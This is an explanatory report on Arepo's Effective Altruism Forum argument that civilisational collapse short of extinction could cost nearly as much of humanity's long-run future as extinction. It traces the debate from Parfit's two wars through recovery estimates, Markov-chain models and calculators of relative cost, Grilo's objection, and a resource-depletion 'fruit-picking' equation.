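# Arepo's argument that catastrophes short of extinction matter almost as much as extinction

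## Parfit's two wars and the standard longtermist ranking, 1984 to 2022

Arepo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a catastrophe that destroys civilisation but leaves survivors could damage the long-run future almost as much as extinction would. Even if the survivors regain modern technology, they must then get through another period when they could destroy themselves, and perhaps many, with fewer resources each time.

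The Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways of doing good. Arepo has argued there since 2022 that catastrophes short of extinction matter almost as much as extinction, first in a sequence of posts called *Courting Virgo* and then in an essay, *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025). Both are written for fellow longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a main consideration, often the main one, in deciding what to do now. Arepo accepts that view but disputes a ranking of disasters that has usually gone with it. The dispute concerns non-extinction catastrophes, which destroy much of civilisation but leave human survivors, and especially collapses, which throw civilisation back to industrial or preindustrial technology.

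Longtermists usually compare options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. By this measure, a small change in the probability of reaching the future can outweigh everything that happens to people now alive, because the future could hold vastly more people than the present.

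### Three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons*

The ranking goes back to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In the closing pages of the main text of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

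Parfit's reason was how long civilisation could last. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. He wrote that if this possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. This is correct, since 10,000 years is a hundred-thousandth of a billion years, and a hundred-thousandth of a day is 0.86 seconds.

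Parfit's ranking does not depend on utilitarianism, and he expected two very different groups to accept it. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would agree with Henry Sidgwick that destroying mankind would be "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes". Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. They would regret losing the highest achievements of these kinds. Parfit thought these were still to come, especially in non-religious ethics, the youngest and least advanced of the disciplines he considered.

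Parfit's comparison depends on recovery, which the passage doesn't mention. He sets a tiny fraction of history against "all of the rest of this history", and that works only if the survivors of the 99% war go on to have the rest, or most of it. He hedges by saying that the difference "may" be this large, but gives no argument that they would. Retellings tend to supply the missing assumption. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, a philosopher's critique of the case for reducing existential risk, opens with the two wars and adds an important claim that Parfit did not make, that recovering from the lesser war would take centuries.

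### Permanent losses and temporary ones

Parfit's billion years took place on Earth. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way (hence Arepo's title). Every year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives, but he calculated that reducing the risk of never getting there by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that for a utilitarian who adds up all welfare and is neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", a phrase quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. He later offered a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential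 catastrophe.

Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it threatens to wipe out humanity and any intelligent successors too early, or to do "permanent and drastic" damage to what they could achieve. A war from which the survivors rebuild falls outside this definition because the damage isn't permanent. It only delays humanity's future, and on this scale a delay loses very little. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated how little. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies beyond humanity's reach, and Ord put the resulting loss of potential at about one part in five billion per year. He was arguing against haste in space travel, but the same figure applies to recovery from a war. If recovery took 10,000 extra years, humanity would lose roughly 0.0002% of its total potential.

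The standard ranking allows that humanity could survive a catastrophe and still lose its future. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, listed three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gave the example of a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and also damages the environment so badly that survivors cannot rebuild. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the possible definitions and favoured one based on lost expected value, under which an event qualifies if it is at least about as bad as premature extinction. Her examples include a war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Under this definition, permanence is a matter of degree. A collapse that cut humanity's chance of a great future by nine-tenths would presumably qualify even if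 the survivors had cars and computers again within 500 years. Arepo's opponents can accept all of this, but they have assumed that few collapses would be anywhere near that bad.

The idea of a time of perils also supports that assumption. This is the period in which a civilisation can destroy itself but is not yet secure against doing so. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets reaching this stage and only some of their civilisations surviving it. Ord calls humanity's time of perils the Precipice and, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, dates its beginning to the first atomic explosion in 1945. A civilisation that gets through this period reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent failure is low and stays low.

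Thorstad shows how much longtermists need there to be a far end. Let each century of human existence have value *v*, and let every century carry the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With *r* at 20%, which is in the range of the gloomier estimates for this century, the whole future is worth four centuries like the present one. That is hardly astronomical. Now suppose that the risk stays at *r* for only *N* centuries and afterwards drops to a much lower level *s*. The expected value becomes

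(1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*) × *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)^*N* × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in each of three perilous centuries and a 0.1% risk per century afterwards (illustrative numbers, not Thorstad's), it has a 51% chance of surviving the perilous period. The expected value of the future is then about 513 centuries, and more than 99% of that value comes after the perilous period, so it is multiplied by (1 − *r*)^*N*, the chance of surviving that period. This factor appears only once because every catastrophe in the model is an extinction, which means humanity never has to go through the perilous period again. Thorstad says in a footnote that he sets aside the distinction between extinction and non-extinction catastrophes.

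### The evidence for recovery

This report uses "recovery" as Arepo does, to mean only regaining the level of technology at which a civilisation can again destroy itself. Arepo complains that other writers use the word for anything from restored industry to space travel.

The best-known estimate comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism. In an extended footnote that Arepo quotes, he put the probability that civilisation would recover from a collapse at 95% or more with current natural resources, and below 90% if humanity has used up easily accessible fossil fuels. He has since given more weight to setbacks short of extinction.

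MacAskill (2022) gives the reasoning behind the number in the notes to *What We Owe the Future*. The death of 99% of today's population would leave some 80 million people, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC if population grew steadily up to modern times. A population that small is compatible with civilisation. But MacAskill passes on a warning about the comparison. He weighed twenty kilograms at the age of six and was perfectly healthy, but dropping to that weight now would kill him.

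He admits that nobody knows how long the peoples of the Americas would have taken to industrialise without European contact, or whether they would have done it at all. By 1500 they had farmed for thousands of years and were not close to industrialising. His case for industrial recovery relies on knowledge of industrial processes, which would very likely outlive a collapse. Enough easily mined coal also remains for a second industrial revolution, provided that the present civilisation does not burn it first. As of 2010, surface coal reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than the roughly 7,400 that the world drew from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds coal worth about 24 exajoules, over half of what the whole world used from 1800 to 1850.

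Luisa Rodriguez studied the question at greater length in a draft written between October 2019 and April 2020. MacAskill gave her some guidance, so the two estimates are not really independent. She considered a deliberately bad case in which the survivors' descendants lose industry and farming and return to hunting and gathering. She thought farming was very likely to begin again, because it had begun separately in several regions once the climate steadied after the last ice age. She was less confident about industrialisation, which has happened only once, but still fairly optimistic.

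She based her timescales on the 200,000 to 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* took to reach a technological society. Scarcer natural resources would slow a repeat, but leftover machines, books and know-how would speed it up, and she guessed that it would be 3 to 90 times faster overall. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years on pessimistic assumptions. To turn these durations into a probability, she estimated how likely humanity was to go extinct from natural causes before recovering. She put the risk at about 1 in 870,000 per year, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, which gave a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery.

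That is a narrow basis for such a high number. The calculation treats natural extinction as the only thing that can stop the survivors, so it leaves out the possibility that society stalls permanently at the level of medieval farming. Rodriguez came to think the draft was too optimistic on this point. When she released it, more than two years after she stopped working on it, she wrote that technological stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely to her, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and the heat would last for hundreds of thousands of years.

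### Relative cost and the one-half test

Arepo measures catastrophes in "units of extinction". The relative cost of a catastrophe, *C*, is an equivalent measure, defined as the expected long-run value lost in the catastrophe divided by the value lost in extinction. Extinction has *C* = 1, and a disaster that doesn't affect humanity's long-run prospects has *C* = 0. *C* can exceed 1 if the catastrophe leads to a future worse than none. The scale makes sense only if extinction would be a great loss, which Greaves points out is open to doubt under some theories of population ethics and some views that give priority to suffering.

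Parfit's ranking then becomes a claim about *C*, although neither he nor Arepo sets out the derivation. If we count only long-run value, and set the future after peace at 1 and the future after extinction at 0, the war that kills 99% leaves a future worth 1 − *C*. Going from peace to that war loses *C*, and going from that war to extinction loses the remaining 1 − *C*. The second loss is bigger only if *C* is below one half, and it is "very much greater" only if *C* is far below one half. The second loss is 19 times the first at *C* = 0.05, nine times at 0.10, and three times at 0.25. Anyone who also gives real weight to people now alive needs an even lower *C* to agree with Parfit, since nearly all the deaths come in the first step.

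MacAskill's 95% chance of recovery gives *C* = 0.05 only if survivors who recover regain all the prospects humanity has today and survivors who fail to recover have none. In that case *C* is the chance of failing to recover, and it rises above 0.10 once the easy fossil fuels are gone. But recovery, as defined above, brings a civilisation only to the start of a new time of perils. If *q* is its prospects at that point as a fraction of humanity's prospects today, a 95% chance of recovery gives *C* = 1 − 0.95*q*, and Parfit's ranking reverses once *q* drops below about 0.53. Arepo found almost no research on *q*.

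MacAskill's notes contain one reason to put *q* below 1. He imagines someone with 90% credence in a model of the world where the chance of collapse in the century after reaching current technology is 1%, and 10% credence in a model where it is 40%. The overall chance is about 5%. If civilisation then collapses, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) raises the credence in the dangerous model to 82%, and the chance of a second collapse after recovery rises to about 33%. MacAskill adds that more realistic starting beliefs would shift less. If one safe century were enough to secure the future, and a second collapse forfeited everything (which is surely too harsh), the example would make *q* 0.67/0.95, or about 0.71, and *C* about 0.33. Extinction would then still be the larger step, but only by a factor of two.

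## Models and estimates of repeated collapse, 2022 to 2024

Before estimating how a second attempt at civilisation would go, Arepo (2022) argued in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that "recovery" is both a vague goal and the wrong one. It is vague because survivors would not retrace history, so nobody could match their technology to a particular year of ours. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, imagines traditional windmills generating electricity for a local grid, for example. It is the wrong goal because longtermists care about whether the survivors' descendants would reach other stars, and have little reason to care whether survivors could reinvent the iPhone.

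Arepo also objected to dividing events into existential catastrophes and everything else, because the chance that survivors never progress further can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions, humanity is already in an "unrecoverable" state. Arepo suggested that even the 2008 financial crisis slightly raised the risk of premature extinction.

### Three models

Later in the same sequence, Arepo modelled civilisation as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability of moving from each one to each of the others. The next move depends only on the current state and not on the route taken to it. The simplest version, the cyclical model, has seven states:

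- **Extinction.** No human descendants remain.
- **Survival.** People struggle to stay alive in the years or decades after an extreme catastrophe.
- **Preindustrial.** Technology is below the level of the first industrial revolution.
- **Industrial.** Civilisation has industry, but nothing powerful enough to bring itself down.
- **Perils.** Civilisation can destroy itself and does not yet have several self-sustaining settlements.
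- **Multiplanetary.** At least two settlements could each carry on, and found others, if the rest disappeared.
- **Interstellar.** Self-sustaining colonies exist in at least two star systems.

A civilisation can leave any state except the extinction and interstellar states. Arepo counts permanent stagnation as a slow route to extinction rather than a separate state, because a society that never gets beyond medieval farming dies when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. The interstellar state represents existential security, because few threats could reach several star systems, and those that could, such as a hostile AI, would probably have struck before a civilisation spread that far.

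The cyclical model gives a fifth time of perils the same odds as the first. The decay model numbers its states by how many collapses came before, so the odds can change. Arepo expects them to get worse, mainly because each civilisation uses up the most accessible resources, though people who remember a catastrophe might handle dangerous technology more carefully and do better for a while. How fast the odds fall affects what longtermists should do now. If they fall quickly, humanity has only a few attempts, and saving reusable materials for later civilisations could matter more than helping the next one rebuild fast. A nuclear war that destroys such materials would then be worse than a pandemic that leaves them intact. If the odds are poor but fall slowly, humanity might need hundreds of attempts, and a lasting harm that lowered the odds of each by a few tenths of a percent would add up to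 a large loss.

The perils-focused model divides the time of perils into "progress years", each with its own level of technology and its own risks. It can therefore account for smaller setbacks, since a civilisation set back ten years has to spend about ten more years in danger. In Arepo's example, the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year, so a ten-year depression adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk. If a collapse would cut the chance of success by a fifth, the depression reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.4%.

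### Why repetition is not enough

Arepo does not derive it, but the cyclical model has a simple consequence for the relative cost *C*. Let *S* be the chance of eventually becoming interstellar from a time of perils. Let *a* be the chance of getting there without another collapse, *c* the chance of a collapse, and *R* the chance that survivors of a collapse recover and so face a new time of perils. Then

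*S* = *a* + *cRS*, so *S* = *a*/(1 − *cR*).

Just after a collapse the chance is *RS*, because the survivors must first recover and then face the same odds as before. The relative cost is therefore

*C* = (*S* − *RS*)/*S* = 1 − *R*.

Both *a* and *c* have dropped out. If *R* is 95%, as MacAskill estimates, and a time of perils has a 60% chance of success and a 30% chance of collapse, humanity's chance of becoming interstellar is 84% now and 80% after a collapse. If the chance of success is only 5% and the chance of collapse is 85%, the figures are 26% and 25%. *C* is 0.05 in both cases. The prospect of repeated collapse reduces the future's value by the same proportion for people today and for the survivors.

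*C* therefore exceeds the chance of failing to recover only if later attempts are worse than the present one. A commenter on *Fruit picking as an existential risk* later separated the same two ideas. One is that used-up resources make rebuilding harder, and the other is that frequent catastrophes keep setting civilisation back. The commenter pointed out that the first could be true without the second, since a single collapse might permanently rule out interstellar expansion.

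The original cyclical model had only one perils state, so users could not represent the view that later attempts would be worse. In *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, Arepo (2023) split that state into the present time of perils, which humanity can never re-enter, and all future ones. In the previous section's formula, *C* = 1 − *Rq*, the split lets users choose *q*, which had been fixed at 1. The revision also dropped the survival state, because Luisa Rodriguez had concluded that survivors would almost certainly get through it.

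Arepo gives three reasons why *q* might differ from 1. Later civilisations would have almost no fossil fuels, but they should benefit from having a ruined civilisation's technology to study and at least one cataclysm to learn from. They would also have to get through the whole time of perils, including their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis, whereas humanity has already got through the decades since 1945.

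The penalty for having to repeat those decades depends on what could go wrong in them. Suppose, with numbers that are not Arepo's, that any collapse has a 95% chance of being followed by recovery, and that the new civilisation has a 20% chance of failing to get from its equivalent of 1945 to its equivalent of today, but is otherwise just like ours. If failure means extinction, *q* is 0.8 and *C* is 0.24. If failure means another collapse, *q* is about 0.99 and *C* is only 0.06, because the civilisation nearly always gets another chance. On most estimates, nuclear near misses were far more likely to cause collapse than extinction. Having to go through them again therefore adds little to *C* unless each further collapse also worsens the civilisation's prospects.

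### The two calculators

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* (2024) introduced two calculators that let users enter their own probabilities. Both make the simplifying assumption that the future is worth a huge constant *V* if humanity's descendants become interstellar and nothing otherwise. Under this assumption, *C* is the proportional drop in the chance of becoming interstellar.

The simple calculator runs the revised cyclical model in a web browser. An early set of Arepo's inputs, "not to be taken too seriously", gives humanity a 0.52 chance of becoming interstellar. The chance falls to 0.23 after a collapse to preindustrial technology, which makes *C* 0.56. Even a civilisation that has already recovered to a future time of perils has a chance of 0.28 and a *C* of 0.47, so more than four-fifths of the loss remains after complete recovery.

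Arepo gives the present time of perils a 51% chance of leading directly to a multiplanetary or secure civilisation. A future time of perils has only a 14% chance of doing so, with a 22% chance of extinction and a 64% chance of another collapse. Recovery (*R*) is fairly likely, at 83%. If later times of perils are given the same odds as the present one, a change Arepo does not try, humanity's chance today of eventually reaching such a civilisation rises from 0.52 to 0.79, and *C* drops from 0.56 to 0.17, which equals 1 − *R*.

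These inputs are averages over all future times of perils, and Arepo calls the tool a blunt instrument. The full calculator combines the decay and perils-focused models and follows each civilisation separately. It takes about 65 parameters, most of which determine how each annual risk changes as technology advances. Arepo ran it on a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario. A third set of inputs came from David Denkenberger, co-founder of ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global disasters.

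| Estimate | Chance of becoming interstellar now | Chance after preindustrial collapse | *C*, preindustrial collapse | *C*, industrial collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculator, Arepo | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Full calculator, Arepo, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Full calculator, Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Full calculator, Arepo, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

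Parfit's ranking holds as long as *C* is below one half. For a preindustrial collapse, only the simple calculator's estimate reverses it. In the pessimistic scenario, which Arepo considers closer to a best guess, the step from collapse to extinction is only 1.3 times as large as the step from the present to collapse. The ratio is 2.7 with Denkenberger's inputs and 4.9 in the optimistic scenario. Parfit's phrase "very much greater" describes the optimistic ratio reasonably well but doesn't fit the pessimistic one at all. His ranking looks safer if the survivors keep industrial technology, because every estimate of *C* for an industrial collapse is below one half, although the simple calculator's is only slightly below.

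The pessimistic scenario has the same structure as the simple estimate. Arepo assumes that survivors would need about 11,000 years to regain industry and would face a natural extinction risk of roughly 1 in 80,000 per year, about ten times the rate Rodriguez used. This gives them an 87% chance of reaching a new time of perils, so *C* would be 0.13 if that attempt were as promising as the present one. The rest of the 0.44 comes from *q*. Arepo assumes that technology takes 3.5 times as long to develop in the next time of perils, and 3.5 times longer again after each further collapse, so each civilisation spends longer exposed to its own weapons. The chance of becoming interstellar is 38% today, 25% at the start of a second civilisation's time of perils, 12% for the third, 4% for the fourth and 1% for the fifth, so on these assumptions being able to rebuild many times is worth very little.

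Collapse can still matter a great deal when *C* is below one half, because priorities depend on each disaster's likelihood as well as its severity. At *C* = 0.44, preventing a collapse is worth as much as preventing an extinction event if the collapse is 2.3 times as likely. Arepo's pessimistic inputs make an industrial collapse about ten times as likely as direct extinction once dangerous technology has matured. When Arepo set the direct extinction risk from technology in times of perils to zero, humanity's chance of becoming interstellar rose by about one percentage point. Removing only the present era's risk of falling back to industrial technology raised it by almost twelve points. But the calculators do not treat AI separately, and someone who expects AI to be the main extinction risk would get a very different comparison.

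The full calculator also estimates how bad lesser events would be compared with extinction. A great-power war without nuclear weapons that set technology back ten years would be 1.9% as bad as extinction in the pessimistic scenario and about 0.15% as bad in the optimistic one. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* describes these as very naive estimates, but even the higher one illustrates Arepo's point about degree. The same method puts the value of saving one life at a few trillionths of the value lost through extinction.

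### "Parfitian fanaticism"

Arepo criticises an attitude to spending as much as a ranking of outcomes. In *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, Arepo calls this attitude "Parfitian fanaticism", meaning the term as a description rather than an insult, and suspects that most longtermists share it. A fanatic in this sense tends to maximise one quantity without regard to risk, in this case the probability of avoiding extinction in the near term.

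A funder who spends a whole longtermist budget on preventing extinction is making a numerical claim, whether or not anyone at the organisation has written it down. The claim is that

(reduction in extinction risk per dollar) > (reduction in collapse risk per dollar) × *C*.

Suppose that nuclear war would cut humanity's chance of becoming interstellar by 51%, and that a funder could do twice as much to prevent one as to prevent extinction by AI. Arepo points out that the funder should then work on nuclear war, even if such a war had almost no chance of killing everyone.

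The inequality is sound, but spending is weak evidence of what funders believe about *C*. Arepo's evidence that they neglect collapse is mostly impressionistic. In one round of grants from the Long Term Future Fund, which also paid for Arepo's early work on the models, 26 of 45 grants went to projects explicitly about AI, and another 6 had a large AI component. Arepo accepts that this focus on AI would be rational if AI risk were much easier to reduce, if other catastrophes were very unlikely, or if a well-behaved AI would soon solve the other problems. Only someone who rejects all three must believe *C* is low to justify the grants. Some large funders, including Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, have programmes for global catastrophic risks that cover both extinction and lesser disasters. Arepo could not tell whether they fund work on the lesser disasters for longtermist reasons.

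### Arbitrary inputs

Arepo acknowledges that the calculators turn guesses into decimals, and says that the inputs are ultimately "pulled out of one's butt". But Arepo argues that several small guesses are better than one big one, and that people who decide where to send money are already guessing without showing their numbers. When the inputs are public, critics can argue about them and find out which ones affect the result most.

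This is a good reason to build the calculators but a weaker reason to trust their output. Breaking a guess into parts helps when people know something about the parts. Arepo loosely based the simple calculator's inputs on eight forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting site. For example, forecasters gave a 69% chance that the world's population would be back above a billion by 3000 if it fell below 400 million by 2100. None of the eight forecasts is about how a second civilisation would get through its time of perils, which is the source of most of the loss in Arepo's results.

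Five other people gave Arepo their own inputs for the simple calculator. Their inputs give a *C* for preindustrial collapse of 0.02, 0.16, 0.19, 0.59 and 0.96 (the calculation is not Arepo's). The 0.16 and the 0.96 come from two researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who answered off the cuff. The 0.59 comes entirely from a low chance of recovery, 41%. The 0.96 comes mostly from the belief that a future time of perils would offer a 3% chance of becoming interstellar, compared with 42% today. As Arepo hoped, the calculator shows the reasons for disagreement, which a single overall guess would have hidden, but it can't settle which estimate is right.

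### Grilo's objection

Vasco Grilo, a Forum writer who has estimated the risks of many kinds of disaster, thinks these catastrophes are too unlikely to matter much. He puts the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, and the chance that the climatic effects of a nuclear war before 2050 kill half the world's population at about 3 in a million. He argues that if one such disaster is this unlikely, the chance of a second after recovery is negligible. His estimates exclude disasters caused by transformative AI.

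Arepo doubts that anyone can give such precise numbers for events with almost no track record. Grilo answered that his numbers already include his uncertainty. If the average of the probabilities he considers possible is one in ten billion, he cannot also think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is above one in a billion. The arithmetic is right, but it shows how much confidence his estimates require. Someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the true annual risk is one in 10,000 must have an average estimate of at least one in a million, which is well over a hundred thousand times Grilo's figure for nuclear extinction.

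Arepo also replied that collapses can do great damage even if direct extinction is extremely rare. Survivors might be exposed to natural disasters for millennia, then spend centuries or longer with biotechnology that could destroy them and without the materials to leave the planet. Grilo conceded that collapse could do lasting harm in this way, but still thought longtermists could judge most projects by lives saved per dollar.

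His objection is mainly about how often collapses happen, whereas *C* measures how bad one would be if it happened. But the two are connected, because if civilisations rarely destroy themselves, survivors who recover will probably get through their next time of perils too, and *q* will be close to 1. Grilo's inputs to the simple calculator give a *C* of 0.02.

Grilo also questions extinction as the benchmark. He doubts that it would mean losing the whole future, because another intelligent species might evolve. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average after a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years, which leaves only a 0.05% chance that no successor appears in time. Arepo replied that advanced intelligence may have been an evolutionary accident, and that a new species would still lack fissile materials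 and could also destroy itself. Arepo also expects the Earth to become unfit for intelligent life much sooner, in 100 to 500 million years. With that change alone, the chance of no successor under Grilo's formula is between 2% and 47%.

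## The resource-depletion argument of October 2025

In October 2025 Arepo published *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, a much simpler argument, made without the calculators, that later civilisations would have worse odds than this one. It has one equation, and its main reason for the worsening odds is that every civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach.

### Three outcomes and an apple tree

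Arepo begins with a new version of Parfit's comparison, which has three outcomes: humanity goes extinct within a few decades, survives on Earth for some 600 million years until the planet becomes uninhabitable, or becomes an interstellar civilisation that lasts for much of the universe's habitable lifetime. Arepo calls the third outcome flourishing, and argues that the difference in value between flourishing and surviving only on Earth is far greater than the difference between surviving only on Earth and early extinction. Drawing on published estimates, Arepo calculates that around 10^16 people would live if humanity stayed on Earth, and up to 10^54 if it settled the accessible universe. On this accounting, a civilisation that recovered from a nuclear war and then lived peacefully on Earth until the end would still have lost almost all the value its future could have had.

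In a comment, the Forum writer Michael Dickens agreed about the relative sizes but pointed out that flourishing could be worse than staying on Earth if humanity spread wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets. Arepo found it hard to imagine wild animals in a civilisation with that much control over its surroundings, but conceded that such a civilisation might produce something much worse, such as planet-wide factory farms.

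As in the earlier models, the survivors' chance of flourishing is their chance of recovery multiplied by their chance of success afterwards. Arepo suspects that longtermists have neglected the second factor because they treat the present civilisation as proof that humans can build an advanced one as many times as necessary. Arepo calls this view "recklessly optimistic" and answers it with a parable.

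Imagine a civilisation that gets all its calories from an immensely tall apple tree. People pick the lowest apples first, then build longer ladders to reach the rest. This can continue indefinitely as long as the ladders keep improving. But if the civilisation falls and loses its ladders, its successor has to start again with short ladders and no low apples. Suppose the first civilisation strips the lowest 100 metres, and each one finds development twice as hard as the one before. The second civilisation will then strip the tree up to 300 metres, and the third up to 700.

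### Resources that burn and resources that scatter

Real civilisations permanently use up some resources, including fossil fuels and fissile materials such as uranium. They spread others, such as phosphorus and copper, so thinly that collecting them again takes a great deal of work, even though these elements cannot be destroyed.

Coal is the best-studied case, and enough of it remains near the surface for a second industrial revolution. Rodriguez thought natural resources might be enough to rebuild civilisation "once or even a few times", but was much less sure about rebuilding it many times. She also found a small example of what Arepo has in mind: people have already extracted most of the sulphur in easily reached volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to get it from pyrite, which takes more advanced chemistry.

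Copper is scarcer than it was, but far from exhausted. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Copper*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, that as of 2015 humanity had mined about 600 million tonnes and identified another 1.5 billion. Undiscovered deposits might hold 3.5 billion more. More than two-thirds of the known copper was still in the ground, though measuring depletion by quantity understates the problem if people mine the best ore first. Flanagan notes that lower ore grades affected production at several American mines in 2025.

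Arepo's claims about refined metal are weaker. Arepo expects much of it to corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years, citing Alan Weisman's book *The World Without Us*. But the passage Arepo quotes describes aluminium dishwasher parts and stainless steel pans that are still solid after 500 years. Rodriguez expects some iron and steel objects to last for thousands of years.

Arepo also estimates that an industrial society living on scrap would lose most of it within a couple of centuries. If metal is recycled once a decade and 5% is lost each time, about half is left after 130 years. Independent work gives a roughly similar timescale. In *Losses and lifetimes of metals in the economy*, Charpentier Poncelet, Helbig and colleagues (2022) modelled what happens to a year's output of 61 metals. Iron and its main alloying metals stay in use for 150 years on average, and a group that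 includes copper and aluminium stays in use for 50. Only about 5% of the iron is still in use after 500 years.

However, Charpentier Poncelet and colleagues count metal as lost once it reaches a landfill or a slag heap, or ends up in another material where it serves no purpose. Wear, corrosion and other losses during use account for only about 2% of total losses for iron and its alloying metals, and 7% for the copper and aluminium group. Much of the rest sits in large heaps that a later civilisation could dig up. Their model also describes a working economy, so it can't show how fast abandoned metal would decay.

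Phosphorus, which crops need and which has no substitute, fits the parable less well than Arepo suggests. Arepo quotes Lewis Dartnell's description of modern farming as a pipeline that strips nutrients from the land and flushes them into the ocean. *Overcoming recycling barriers to transform global phosphorus management* (Raniro, Serrano-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) confirms that 80% to 95% of mined phosphorus goes to waste. But much of it stays in farm soil and freshwater sediment, which have accumulated more than 3,200 million tonnes, or about 120 years of current demand. *Managing the reduction of soil phosphorus can prolong global reserves of fertilizer* (Mcdowell, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) found that 27% of soils hold more phosphorus than crops need. Not all the phosphorus that enters rivers reaches the sea, either. *Human alterations to global riverine phosphorus fluxes to the ocean*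 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that dams are trapping more of it in the Northern Hemisphere, although southern rivers are carrying more.

Plenty of phosphate rock is left too. *Phosphate Rock* (Jasinski, 2026), another US Geological Survey summary, reports reserves of 73 billion tonnes, enough for about 290 years of mining at the current rate, and no imminent shortage. But about 50 billion of those tonnes are in Morocco, so a civilisation without long-distance shipping might be unable to get most of the world's phosphate.

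A collapse this century would therefore leave the next civilisation with some resources, though poorer ones. That might not be true after several more collapses. Arepo's argument depends on how many extra years the next civilisation would need, which none of these figures measure.

### The equation and its inputs

Arepo gives the *k*th civilisation this chance of getting through its time of perils without a collapse:

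*p*(*k*) = (1 − *r*)^(*N* × friction^(*k* − 1)).

Here *r* is the annual risk that a civilisation uses a technology that causes its collapse. *N* is the number of years the present civilisation needs from the start of its time of perils until it settles other stars. Friction is the factor by which each collapse lengthens that period, so with a friction of 2 the second civilisation needs 2*N* years and the third 4*N*. The odds of settling other stars worsen after each collapse, as in the earlier decay model, but here only because the danger lasts longer. Arepo dates the present time of perils from 1945 and subtracts the 80 years humanity has already survived, which leaves *N* − 80 years.

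The two lower values of *r*, 0.1% and 0.3%, come from estimates collected by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley. These put the annual chance of nuclear war between 0.02% and 0.38%, of a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity at about 0.1%, and of an AI catastrophe at about 0.07%. The highest figures add up to 0.55%, so 0.3% is not a worst case.

Arepo based the highest value, 1.6%, on how close the world has come to nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. During the same crisis, Vasily Arkhipov was the only one of three commanding officers on a Soviet submarine to oppose a nuclear launch. Stanislav Petrov later declined to report an apparent American strike that turned out to be a false alarm. Arepo puts the chance of avoiding nuclear war at 67% for the missile crisis, 70% for the submarine incident and 75%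 for the false alarm. Multiplied together, these give a 35% chance of avoiding nuclear war, equivalent to a risk of 1.3% a year over 80 years, which Arepo raises to 1.6% to allow for other near misses and other weapons. The method probably overstates the risk of collapse, because it treats any nuclear launch as the end of a civilisation and because Kennedy's estimate may already cover some of the danger from the submarine.

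The values of *N* are chosen more casually. The shortest, 120 years, comes from doubling Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed to build a Mars colony. The middle one, 155 years, runs to 2100, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance of a self-sustaining Mars colony by then. The longest, 360 years, comes from the two most conservative answers in a poll of five effective altruists. Arepo acknowledges that a Mars colony falls far short of settling other stars, but a larger *N* would only strengthen the argument, because friction would then multiply a longer period.

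Friction is the hardest input to estimate, and Arepo doubts that anyone can get it right "even to within orders of magnitude". A value of 1.4 (the square root of 2) describes a world where nuclear power, thrift or leftover wreckage makes up for most of what is missing. At a value of 4, a few fossil fuels remain and nuclear power helps, or civilisation industrialises again in sunny regions. At 16, most energy has to come from solar power no more efficient than today's, or problems such as scarce minerals, disease and a hotter climate multiply one another. Arepo thinks the true value could be well above 16.

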